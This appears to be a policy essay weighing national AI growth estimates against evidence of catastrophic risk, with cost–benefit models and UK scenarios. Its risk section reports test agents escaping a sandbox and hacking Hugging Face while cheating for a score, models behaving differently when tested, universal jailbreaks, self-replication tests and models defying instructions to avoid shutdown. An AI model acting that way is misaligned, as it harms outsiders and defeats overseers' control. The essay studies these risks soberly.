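By December the claim had changed. The Hans India's *Australian govt releases national AI plan* carried a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the Commission had found strict regulation could cost the economy A$116 billion over ten years. The National AI Plan abandoned ten proposed mandatory safeguards.

For that to be true, strict regulation would have to stop Australian firms from gaining anything from AI for a decade. No serious proposal would do this, and the safeguards in question applied to high-risk uses. The Commission's final report says that it could not directly estimate the effect of AI reforms. It did estimate the benefits of its data proposals, but chose not to guess for AI. Still, it was predictable that people would connect a large number to a warning about regulation when the Commission put them next to each other.

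### Canada's 3%

The Government of Canada says its strategy will help produce a 3% increase in GDP, "representing nearly $200 billion". The Star's *Canada says AI strategy will help create 250,000 jobs* (2026) repeated both numbers, but the two are inconsistent.

The claim that C$200 billion is 3% of GDP is not true for any year in the strategy's period. GDP would have to be about C$6.7 trillion, but Canada's is a little over C$3 trillion a year, and 3% of that is about C$100 billion. If GDP grew by 4% a year including inflation, it would be perhaps C$4.5 trillion by 2034, the latest date in the strategy's list of outcomes, and 3% would be C$135 billion. It would not reach C$6.7 trillion until the mid-2040s.

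The government may have added up the gain over several years, since two years of a full 3% at today's prices would be about C$200 billion, or it may have combined separate estimates. The strategy also mentions a forecast that generative AI alone could add C$187 billion a year by 2030, which is "nearly $200 billion" but about 6% of today's economy. The launch announcement, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), doesn't settle the question, because it promises an additional C$200 billion of growth in a sentence that also contains a five-year target for jobs and a 2034 target for adoption.

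The gain is also hard to call additional, because the strategy forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Over ten years that compounds to between 3% and about 12%, so even at the low end Canada would get its 3% without the strategy.

The target of 60% business adoption by 2034 is also very ambitious. It is about the highest rate that Filippucci and colleagues expect for any G7 country in their fast scenario, although the definitions of adoption differ. A firm that uses AI lightly would count toward the target but add little to GDP.

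### What a regulator would add or remove

Nearly all of these figures compare an economy that uses AI with a hypothetical one that doesn't. A government deciding whether to create an institute or a regulator needs to compare the economy with that body to the economy without it. It could accept the £400 billion figure and still not know whether a regulator would raise or lower it by £10 billion.

ATSE comes closest to the right comparison because it compares a case under current policy with one under its proposals. But its A$25–45 billion estimate is for a package of six priorities: clearer standards and regulations, training, computing, data, research talent and regional centres. ATSE lists a safety institute among the things that support an AI economy and calls its absence in Australia a critical gap, but does not include it in the six priorities.

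In the Productivity Commission's formula, the economic gain is proportional to adoption, which the Commission sets at 70% of the tasks AI can help with. Each ten percentage points of adoption are therefore worth about A$17 billion a year. A regulator could reduce the gain by that amount if it scared firms into cutting their use to 60%, or increase it by that amount if it reassured them enough to reach 80%. A government would need to find out which effect is more likely, which is disputed and which the formula does not estimate.

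The estimates are even less useful for judging a power to halt frontier models. The OECD scenarios assume only the language models of 2023 and some software built on them. In principle, a British regulator could block every new frontier model for ten years and Britain could still gain most of the £400 billion, if firms kept adopting existing models. Britain would lose the extra benefit of more capable AI, which the £400 billion does not include. That loss could be far larger than £400 billion, since Filippucci and colleagues note that some economists expect growth to accelerate if AI surpasses people at all cognitive work. AI that capable is also what people who fear catastrophe are most eager to stop.

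## How strong the evidence of catastrophic risk is

AI has never caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires. Advisers have to infer the risk from laboratory tests, smaller incidents, trends in what AI can do, and expert judgement.

Any catastrophe would need several things to go wrong, and most of the evidence concerns only one or two of them. A terrorist could kill many people with an AI model's help only if the model gave useful help, its safeguards failed, the terrorist managed the rest of the plan, and public defences failed. People would lose control of an AI system only if it acted against their wishes, was able to evade them, and kept evading them after they noticed.

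### Laboratory tests

Tests are best at showing what a model can do. AISI published the results of two years of testing in December 2025. Non-experts who used AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI did this work in a real laboratory, where non-experts who used AI also succeeded at difficult practical tasks.

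This is good evidence that AI removes some of the obstacles that used to limit dangerous biology to specialists, but much weaker evidence about how likely a pandemic is. "Five times as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. The tests also can't measure how many people want to start a pandemic, or whether they could get the materials and avoid the police.

AISI also tested safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, for every system it examined. But the time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user, but probably not a determined group. AISI saw less progress in protecting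 open-weight models.

The most striking evidence on loss of control comes from AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models would probably fail in real conditions, partly because they struggle to obtain and keep computing power. The tests show growing ability but provide little evidence about whether models are inclined to replicate, and AISI had no evidence of a model trying to do so without being instructed.

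Tests can also overstate or understate the danger. Success in a controlled environment may overstate it because the outside world is harder. But AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. So success on a test is fairly strong evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is weak evidence that it doesn't. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a topic for research.

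### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyber-attacks and had relaxed their usual restrictions, according to The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in ‘Unprecedented’ Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing*. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their isolated environment and reach the internet. They were apparently looking for information that would improve their test score. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion.

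The incident shows that containment can fail at a leading developer. It also shows that agents in the real world can combine skills that researchers usually measure separately, and that they can harm an outsider while pursuing an ordinary goal.

The Hugging Face hack does not show that the agents wanted freedom or power. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the system had done what people asked and had cheated to do it. People also regained control, and nobody died. Because the agents' restrictions had been relaxed, the incident is less informative about products that the public uses. But developers have to relax restrictions to find out how dangerous their newest models are, so the same conditions will recur.

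Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the recent incidents mainly point to engineering errors and not to existential risk, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). He may be right, but an engineering error in a sufficiently capable system could still be catastrophic. If LeCun is right, such incidents should become rarer as engineers fix the faults, but fixing one fault at a time won't be enough if more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. A single incident can't settle which will happen, though OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), suggests more than one isolated bug, since its headings include tampering with infrastructure and unauthorised communication.

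Hugging Face analysed the attack with a freely available Chinese model because safeguards on the leading American models blocked requests containing the attackers' login details.

### Trends and AISI's letter

Tests and incidents concern models that already exist, but a new regulator would mostly deal with later ones, so advisers extrapolate. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

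Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the length of the tasks a model can complete by eight, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 28. A forecast therefore depends heavily on which recent months the forecaster uses to estimate the rate. Even a correct forecast of when a model might gain an ability would not show whether anyone would come to harm.

The most worrying trend is the use of AI to build better AI. Burnham read to MPs from a letter on this subject, which AISI's directors wrote on 29 November 2026 and the government published the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warns that AI could outpace human oversight, but adds the qualification "though remain highly uncertain". The directors also see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable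 systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Inc. Russia gives the figures behind the warning. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents whose daily output equaled almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

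These are large changes, but they don't translate directly into faster progress. Suppose that all research tasks take equally long and have to happen one after another. If AI did 26% of them instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 35% faster. The real effect could be bigger, since AI contributes substantially to more than 90% of Anthropic's research, or smaller, since somebody has to check what the agents produce.

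AISI's argument doesn't depend on full automation, which AISI has not observed. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This is plausible, and it explains how oversight could weaken gradually without any dramatic escape. But it is an argument about what could happen, and de Zoete and Burnikell admit that progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power or training data, or by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

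Much of their data also comes from the developers. An estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, has a similar weakness. Anthropic commissioned METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR attributed 80% of a recent acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. But Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence for this estimate. The company said the details might help competitors. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the number, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

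People retelling AISI's warning can easily drop thequalifier "highly uncertain", as ITPro did. Readers can also easily mistake high uncertainty for low probability. AISI doesn't know how fast progress will be, so it could be too cautious or not cautious enough.

### What the expert assessments concluded

Experts can weigh things that nobody has measured, such as how well hospitals would cope with an engineered disease. The two broadest recent assessments are the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's preliminary report.

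Countries at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which came out in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

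On misuse, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would seriously help novices make biological weapons. On loss of control, it concludes that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving at some of them, such as working autonomously. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Dear Hueman's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Capabilities Outpacing Safeguards*, but the report treats this as a baseline, not proof that the problem is solved.

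The newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, has 40 members from countries including the United States, China and Russia. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face incident, and a full report is due in 2027.

The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It expects that advanced AI may let novices do harm in areas including cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also finds that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and cites laboratory cases in which models broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

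The two assessments sound different but are compatible, because a system may be too weak to escape human control even though nobody can reliably control a stronger one. Neither group puts a probability on catastrophe. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be, since Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN panel's members affirmed a broad consensus but did not each endorse every point.

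METR came to a similar view about a single company. Its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR also called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

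This is probably the most useful finding for a government, because it explains why the risk is low now. Good safeguards might keep more capable models safe too, but if the risk is low mainly because today's models have limited capability, the finding becomes less reassuring with each better model. AISI's trends suggest that better models are arriving quickly. METR's conclusion therefore supports both people who think today's models are tolerable and people who want much stronger safeguards for later ones.

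Joint statements by worried experts are weaker evidence than these assessments. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reports that in May 2024, 25 prominent scientists, including Hinton, urged governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains this decade or next. People who sign such a paper already agree with it, so their number is poor evidence of how common the view is. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about the danger even though all three know the technology extremely well.

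### The sceptical case

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the best-argued sceptical case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept most of the facts about AI's progress, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as much of mathematics and programming, and its performance on open-ended tasks.

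If so, many of the trends cover the wrong abilities. A model can practise software tasks millions of times because a computer can check at once whether the code works, but it can't practise taking over a country this way. A steep rise on software tests would therefore give a government little evidence of an AI system's ability to outmanoeuvre people over months in a complicated world. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. AISI partly agrees, since it lists ambiguous results among the things that might slow progress.

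Their argument works better against loss of control than against misuse. A hospital may need years to reorganise itself around AI because it must follow procurement rules and protect patients, but a criminal gang has neither constraint. According to LBC, Andy Burnham told MPs that there had been more reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Victims may have become better at recognising AI's involvement, but the increase gives little reason to think that attackers are slow to adopt it. Developers also adopt their own technology unusually quickly, so slow change elsewhere gives little protection against an accident inside a laboratory.

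Kapoor and colleagues still want institutional reform, and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence. Resilience is useful whoever is right about the evidence. A hospital that can keep operating during a cyber-attack is better off whether the attacker is a teenager, a state or an escaped AI agent. Resilience would help less against a disaster large enough to overwhelm ordinary defences, which is the case that worries people most.

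### The evidence dilemma and California's answer

The UN panel describes an evidence dilemma in which policymakers need evidence before making important decisions but may get it too late to act. That description covers only the danger of waiting. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, also considers the danger of acting early, since premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. Bengio and colleagues likewise recognise that acting early can entrench ineffective measures.

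The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" when he launched the panel's report, according to UN News (2026). He also said that people could no longer claim they did not know. That claim is fair for harms already under way but too strong for catastrophic risk, which the panel largely says nobody can yet measure properly. The panel's mandate excludes policy recommendations, so the call not to wait is Guterres's own judgement about whether acting too early or too late would be worse.

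California's expert group proposed a way to act without first settling that question. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models in 2024 and asked for advice on what to do instead. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Bommasani, one of the three sceptics, was a lead writer of the report, so people who doubt the most alarming forecasts can still support its approach.

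The group mainly wanted governments to make rules that produce evidence. Developers would disclose more about their safety practices, security and testing. Whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models would get legal protection, and an incident reporting system would help officials find patterns. The group wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened with tobacco, when companies knew more than the public about the harm their products did. It also thought governments could use simulations, tests and historical experience without waiting for harm to occur.

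California has since required large developers to report critical safety incidents. Infostart reported that 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called in October 2026 for a body that would register and publish serious incidents and set containment standards for the whole industry.

The Hugging Face case shows why reporting should be compulsory. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it about a week before OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*. If the agents had done the same damage to OpenAI's internal systems, the public might never have found out. Compulsory reporting would also reduce the problem with AISI's data, because government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, according to the UN panel. Companies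 could give sensitive details to officials without publishing them, which would address much of the concern about competitors.

If incident reports tripled while the use of AI agents grew tenfold, the rate of reported incidents would have fallen by 70%. To interpret incident reports, a regulator would therefore need to know how much companies use their agents, including inside their own laboratories. It would also need a definition of a near miss that companies can't easily interpret in their own favour.

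Even good reports don't oblige anyone to act on them. Karnofsky favours early commitments that companies can revise as they learn more. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises a particular safeguard if a model shows a particular ability. A government could similarly announce in advance which test results or incidents would lead to stricter rules. Otherwise, officials could respond to each worrying report by waiting for the next one.

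Disclosure works best for dangers that build up through smaller failures, as cyber-attacks and agents that escape from tests probably do. It works much less well if the first clear sign of trouble comes too late. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, AISI warned that signs of AI improving itself without human involvement may appear only once the process has begun. A first attack with an engineered virus might also come without useful near misses, because the people planning it would not report their failed attempts.

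California's approach therefore reduces the dilemma but does not remove it. Disclosure costs much less than a ban, and a government would have little reason to regret it if the danger turned out to be slight. But ministers would still have to decide how much precaution to take against a sudden catastrophe before the reports could help them.

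## Whether gain and catastrophe can be compared: cost–benefit analysis and scenarios

Ministers deciding how much precaution to take need a way to weigh a likely economic gain against an unlikely disaster. Governments already do this on a small scale. British officials considering a crash barrier put a money value on the lives it would save and compare that with the cost of building it. This method works badly for an AI catastrophe, mainly because nobody knows the probabilities, but it can still show which disagreements matter most.

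### Expected value and the Treasury's rules

To find the expected value of a policy, an official lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability and adds up the results. A one-in-ten chance of losing £50 million has an expected cost of £5 million, so a safeguard that removed the risk for £3 million would be worth buying. Cost–benefit analysis does this for all of a policy's gains and losses in a common unit, usually money.

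Analysts can estimate the probabilities for a crash barrier from accident records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. HM Treasury, in *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its rulebook for appraising government proposals, warns that estimating probabilities is often "challenging and subjective". Errors in those estimates matter more when the possible loss is very large. Chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 both feel like "very unlikely", and no existing evidence could distinguish them, but the expected loss is ten times larger in the first case. The Treasury tells officials to consider rare and extreme outcomes "proportionately", and notes that the usual ranges often miss them. A range that covers 90% of outcomes can easily leave out a disaster with a 1% chance.

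Several of the Treasury's other rules suit an AI regulator poorly. The standard period for appraising a regulation is ten years, so the benefit of preventing a catastrophe in year 15 is left out. Officials normally count only effects on UK residents, although an engineered virus would kill people everywhere. They also generally treat national security as impossible to value in money. For defence projects, they usually take the goal as given and look for the cheapest way to meet it. This approach could help them choose between two ways of guarding a model's weights, but not decide how much growth to give up for security.

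The Treasury also tells officials to leave GDP out when they compare options, because few proposals are large enough to change it measurably. They may mention GDP when explaining why a policy is needed. So officials could cite the £400 billion gain from AI early in a business case, but they should not use it to choose between an institute and a regulator.

### An illustration with British numbers

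As an illustration, suppose that an AI-assisted pandemic would kill 1% of the UK's people, or about 690,000. At £2 million per life, the loss would be £1.38 trillion. A safeguard that cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%, would be worth about £1.4 billion.

If the safeguard cost £38 billion of output, the most that the Commons business committee thought AI could add in its first year, it would break even only if it cut the pandemic's probability by about 2.75 percentage points, since £38 billion is about 2.75% of £1.38 trillion. If the pandemic had a 1% chance of happening without the safeguard, even a perfect safeguard would not break even.

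The £2 million is close to the official figure. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* puts the average cost of a road death at £2,411,659, which would lower the break-even point to 2.3 points. The health service's method, which values each year of life in full health (a quality-adjusted life year), gives a similar figure. The health department uses £70,000 per year when it appraises policies, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). If a typical victim loses 40 such years, that comes to £2.8 million, or about £2.1 million after discounting the later years at the Treasury's rate for health. But NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service, generally uses only £20,000 to £30,000 a year, which would cut the value of a life by roughly half or more.

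American officials use much higher values. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley cite the US Department of Transportation's figure of $11.8 million, or roughly £9 million.

HM Treasury warns that its figure is the value of a small change in risk, not the value of a life. The figure suits the 0.1-point cut quite well, because the cut lowers each resident's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. The official value of that reduction is £20 a person, or £1.4 billion for 69 million people. The £1.38 trillion is harder to defend, since nobody would accept that sum in exchange for 690,000 deaths. It also leaves out the damage to hospitals, businesses and public order if so many people died at once.

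| Change to the illustration | Cut in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 2.75 points |
| £9 million per life | 0.6 points |
| Catastrophe kills 38 million people in Britain | 0.05 points |
| Catastrophe kills 1,000 people in Britain | No cut is large enough |
| Safeguard costs £380 million | 0.03 points |
| Safeguard costs £38 billion every year for ten years | 27.5 points |

The value of a life matters less than the other inputs. Using the American figure changes the answer by a factor of about four and a half, but the number of deaths can change it by a factor of thousands. The House of Lords committee set its threshold for a catastrophe at 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of damage. Shulman and Thornley set theirs at 5 billion deaths worldwide, which would mean about 38 million in Britain if everyone faced the same risk. Two people who agree that a catastrophe has a 1% chance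 could therefore still disagree about what to do, because they have different death tolls in mind.

The cost of the safeguard matters just as much. A one-year delay costs £38 billion if the country catches up afterwards, but about ten times as much if it stays a year behind for a decade. Hardly any regulator would cost even £38 billion, which is a full year's gain in the most optimistic scenario. A regulator that cost 1% of that, or £380 million, would need to cut the probability of catastrophe by only about 1 in 3,600 to justify its cost. A minister who rejected it on these numbers would have to believe that it would cut the probability by less. That is still hard to judge, but it is more useful to debate than whether safety matters more than growth.

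### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models the most extreme version of this choice. He imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but carries some chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it, and if humanity survives, it keeps the higher consumption permanently.

The decision depends on three quantities. The first two are the growth rate, *g*, and the yearly chance of extinction, δ. The third, *v*, is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 for an American who consumes $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. It is worth running the AI for longer as long as

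δ × *v* ≤ *g*.

In Jones's example, if the yearly risk is 1%, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and adds 10%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12% and society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risks. Anyone using this comparison to make a decision would need to know which risk is closer to the truth, and experts' estimates of the danger differ by much more than a factor of two.

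Society eventually stops even where it is worth starting, because richer people value life more highly relative to extra consumption. With a 1% risk, they stop when *v* reaches 10. How long this takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling. In Jones's calibration, the average American has already reached six-sevenths of that ceiling, so even infinite wealth could improve life by only a sixth.

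The result depends heavily on γ. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ at 3, the acceptable risk is 2%.

The UK government's official value for γ is 1 (HM Treasury, *Discounting*, 2026), the value at which the acceptable risk in Jones's model is highest. In June 2026, an independent study commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended raising it to 1.25 and gave a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. In Jones's model, the acceptable chance of extinction falls from 33% when γ is 1 to about 13% at 1.25 and about 8% at 1.5. The Treasury uses γ to discount the benefits of ordinary projects such as roads, and presumably nobody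 chose its value with extinction in mind. But the example shows how much the acceptable risk can depend on a technical assumption that few ministers have heard of.

The model can also be used to estimate roughly how much risk the gains in national reports could justify. The highest OECD estimate for Britain is 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. With *v* at 6, that would justify a yearly extinction risk of no more than about 0.2%, and the lowest estimate, 0.4 points, would justify less than 0.1%. The chatbots behind those estimates are unlikely to cause extinction. Jones points out that the gains and dangers probably go together, since an AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. A report that weighs the growth from today's models against the dangers of future ones, or the reverse, is comparing two different technologies.

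### Longer lives

In a second version of the model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, growth would be 2% a year. Jones also considers a case where AI improves medicine enough to halve yearly mortality, which in his model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-off chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

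| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is barely better than 10% growth. Longer life is much better than either, because it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. So the best argument for taking risks with AI is probably medical, and the national reports that express AI's benefits as a percentage of GDP use one of the weaker arguments. Few of these reports, though, promise anything close to doubled lifespans.

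If AI brings only wealth, people who give more weight to future generations should accept less risk, because extinction would destroy more of what they value. If AI also lengthens lives, they should accept more risk, because every later generation benefits. In one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk exceeds 90%, which most people would probably take as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions.

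One of those assumptions is that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view would lead to more caution. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, an online extension of his work, considers such a pause. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, the results favoured a pause in some cases.

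Jones's decision-maker can also switch AI off for the whole world, which no national government can do. People in poorer countries should be more willing to accept the risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. This gives some support to the African governments that put growth first, although people in richer countries would bear part of the risk.

### What governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

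Shulman and Thornley ask how much the US government should spend on preventing catastrophes. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% a decade, so an American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

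Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, including vaccines, monitoring for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume the package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is still $646 billion, well above the cost. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

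They leave out the value of people who would never be born if humanity died out. Including it could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and they think no democracy would keep such a policy for long. About 80% of the years of life in their calculation belong to Americans who are already alive. People who think extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves will find this approach too narrow, but it makes the conclusion harder for everyone else to dismiss.

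The main objection is that the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a guess. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and argue that the package would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That may be right, but it is an appeal to intuition. On their most cautious assumptions, the package fails the cost–benefit test if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

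The cost–benefit argument is stronger for pandemics. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and one estimate put its cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, even if nobody ever engineers a virus. No similar calculation exists for loss of control of AI, because it has never happened.

The calculation is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list. By their figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000, so the calculation makes a strong case for funding research and probably for a well-staffed testing institute. It makes a much weaker case for limits on training, because their main cost is lost growth, not government spending. Shulman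 and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of useful products and cures.

Discounting matters too, because governments pay for safeguards now and the safeguards may not prevent anything until much later. The standard British rate has been 3.5% a year, with 1.5% for effects on life and health. Both rates include one percentage point for "catastrophic risk", an allowance for disasters and other shocks that officials don't normally appraise. The allowance makes future benefits count for less, which is sensible for a bridge that might not survive a disaster but makes little sense for a policy meant to prevent one.

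To fix this, Freeman and Groom recommend a standard discount rate of 3% and a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which pay off most when society is in serious trouble. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. AI safeguards seem to qualify too. At 1.5%, the $646 billion in Shulman and Thornley's calculation becomes about $1.1 trillion. For the largest projects, Freeman and Groom want officials to analyse the effects on welfare directly instead of relying on a standard rate. The Treasury has said it will cut the main rate to 3%, according to the radio station WDEZ.

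### Extreme tails and worst cases

Sometimes the expected loss has no finite value. If every tenfold increase in a disaster's size makes it only five times less likely, each larger disaster adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change might be like this. When people have little data about extreme outcomes, the probabilities they assign to those outcomes fall too slowly for the total to stay finite, and cost–benefit analysis appears to justify paying almost anything to avoid them.

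AI fits this description at least as well as the climate, since the data are even thinner. But William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result requires losses with no upper limit. Losses in Jones's model do have a limit, because extinction takes everyone's lives and nothing more. Weitzman's argument would also justify unlimited spending on asteroids, runaway physics experiments and any other imaginable danger, so it can't help a government choose between them. His work is more useful as a warning that an average over likely outcomes may leave out most of the expected harm.

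A government could also ignore probabilities and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule philosophers call maximin. This rule seems to favour a ban on frontier training, because the worst result of going ahead is extinction, while the worst result of stopping is slower growth. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody lives this way. Someone who did would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

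For AI, it isn't clear which policy has the better worst case. A country that stopped developing AI might later lose millions of people to a natural pandemic that an AI-designed vaccine could have prevented, or lose a war to a state that kept developing it. If both choices could end in mass death, the rule gives little guidance unless someone judges which scenarios are too improbable to count. The rule is most persuasive when a precaution requires little sacrifice and the danger is not extremely unlikely, but maximising expected value would usually justify the precaution then too.

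### Five British scenarios for 2030

A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future. Planners use several, without assigning them probabilities, and ask how well a policy would perform in each. They look for a policy that works acceptably in all of them, even if it isn't the best in any.

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published five AI scenarios for 2030 before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. It built them from five critical uncertainties:

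- how capable AI systems become
- who owns and controls them, and who has access
- how safe they are
- how much people and businesses use them, and for what
- how far countries cooperate or compete

These combine into quite different futures, and a power to halt a frontier model would be much more useful in some than in others. The last column below is a rough judgement and not part of the government's work.

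| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Value of a power to halt a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable open-source models act with a lot of autonomy and cause serious harm through misuse and accidents | High before release, almost none afterwards |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable but narrow systems replace workers, and the public turns against AI | Low |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems are in many hands, and criminals have plenty of tools | Low, because there are too many systems |
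| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very capable general systems spread through the economy, and nobody can test them fully | High, if officials dare to use it |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is modest and businesses struggle to use AI | Low, but the power would also cost little |

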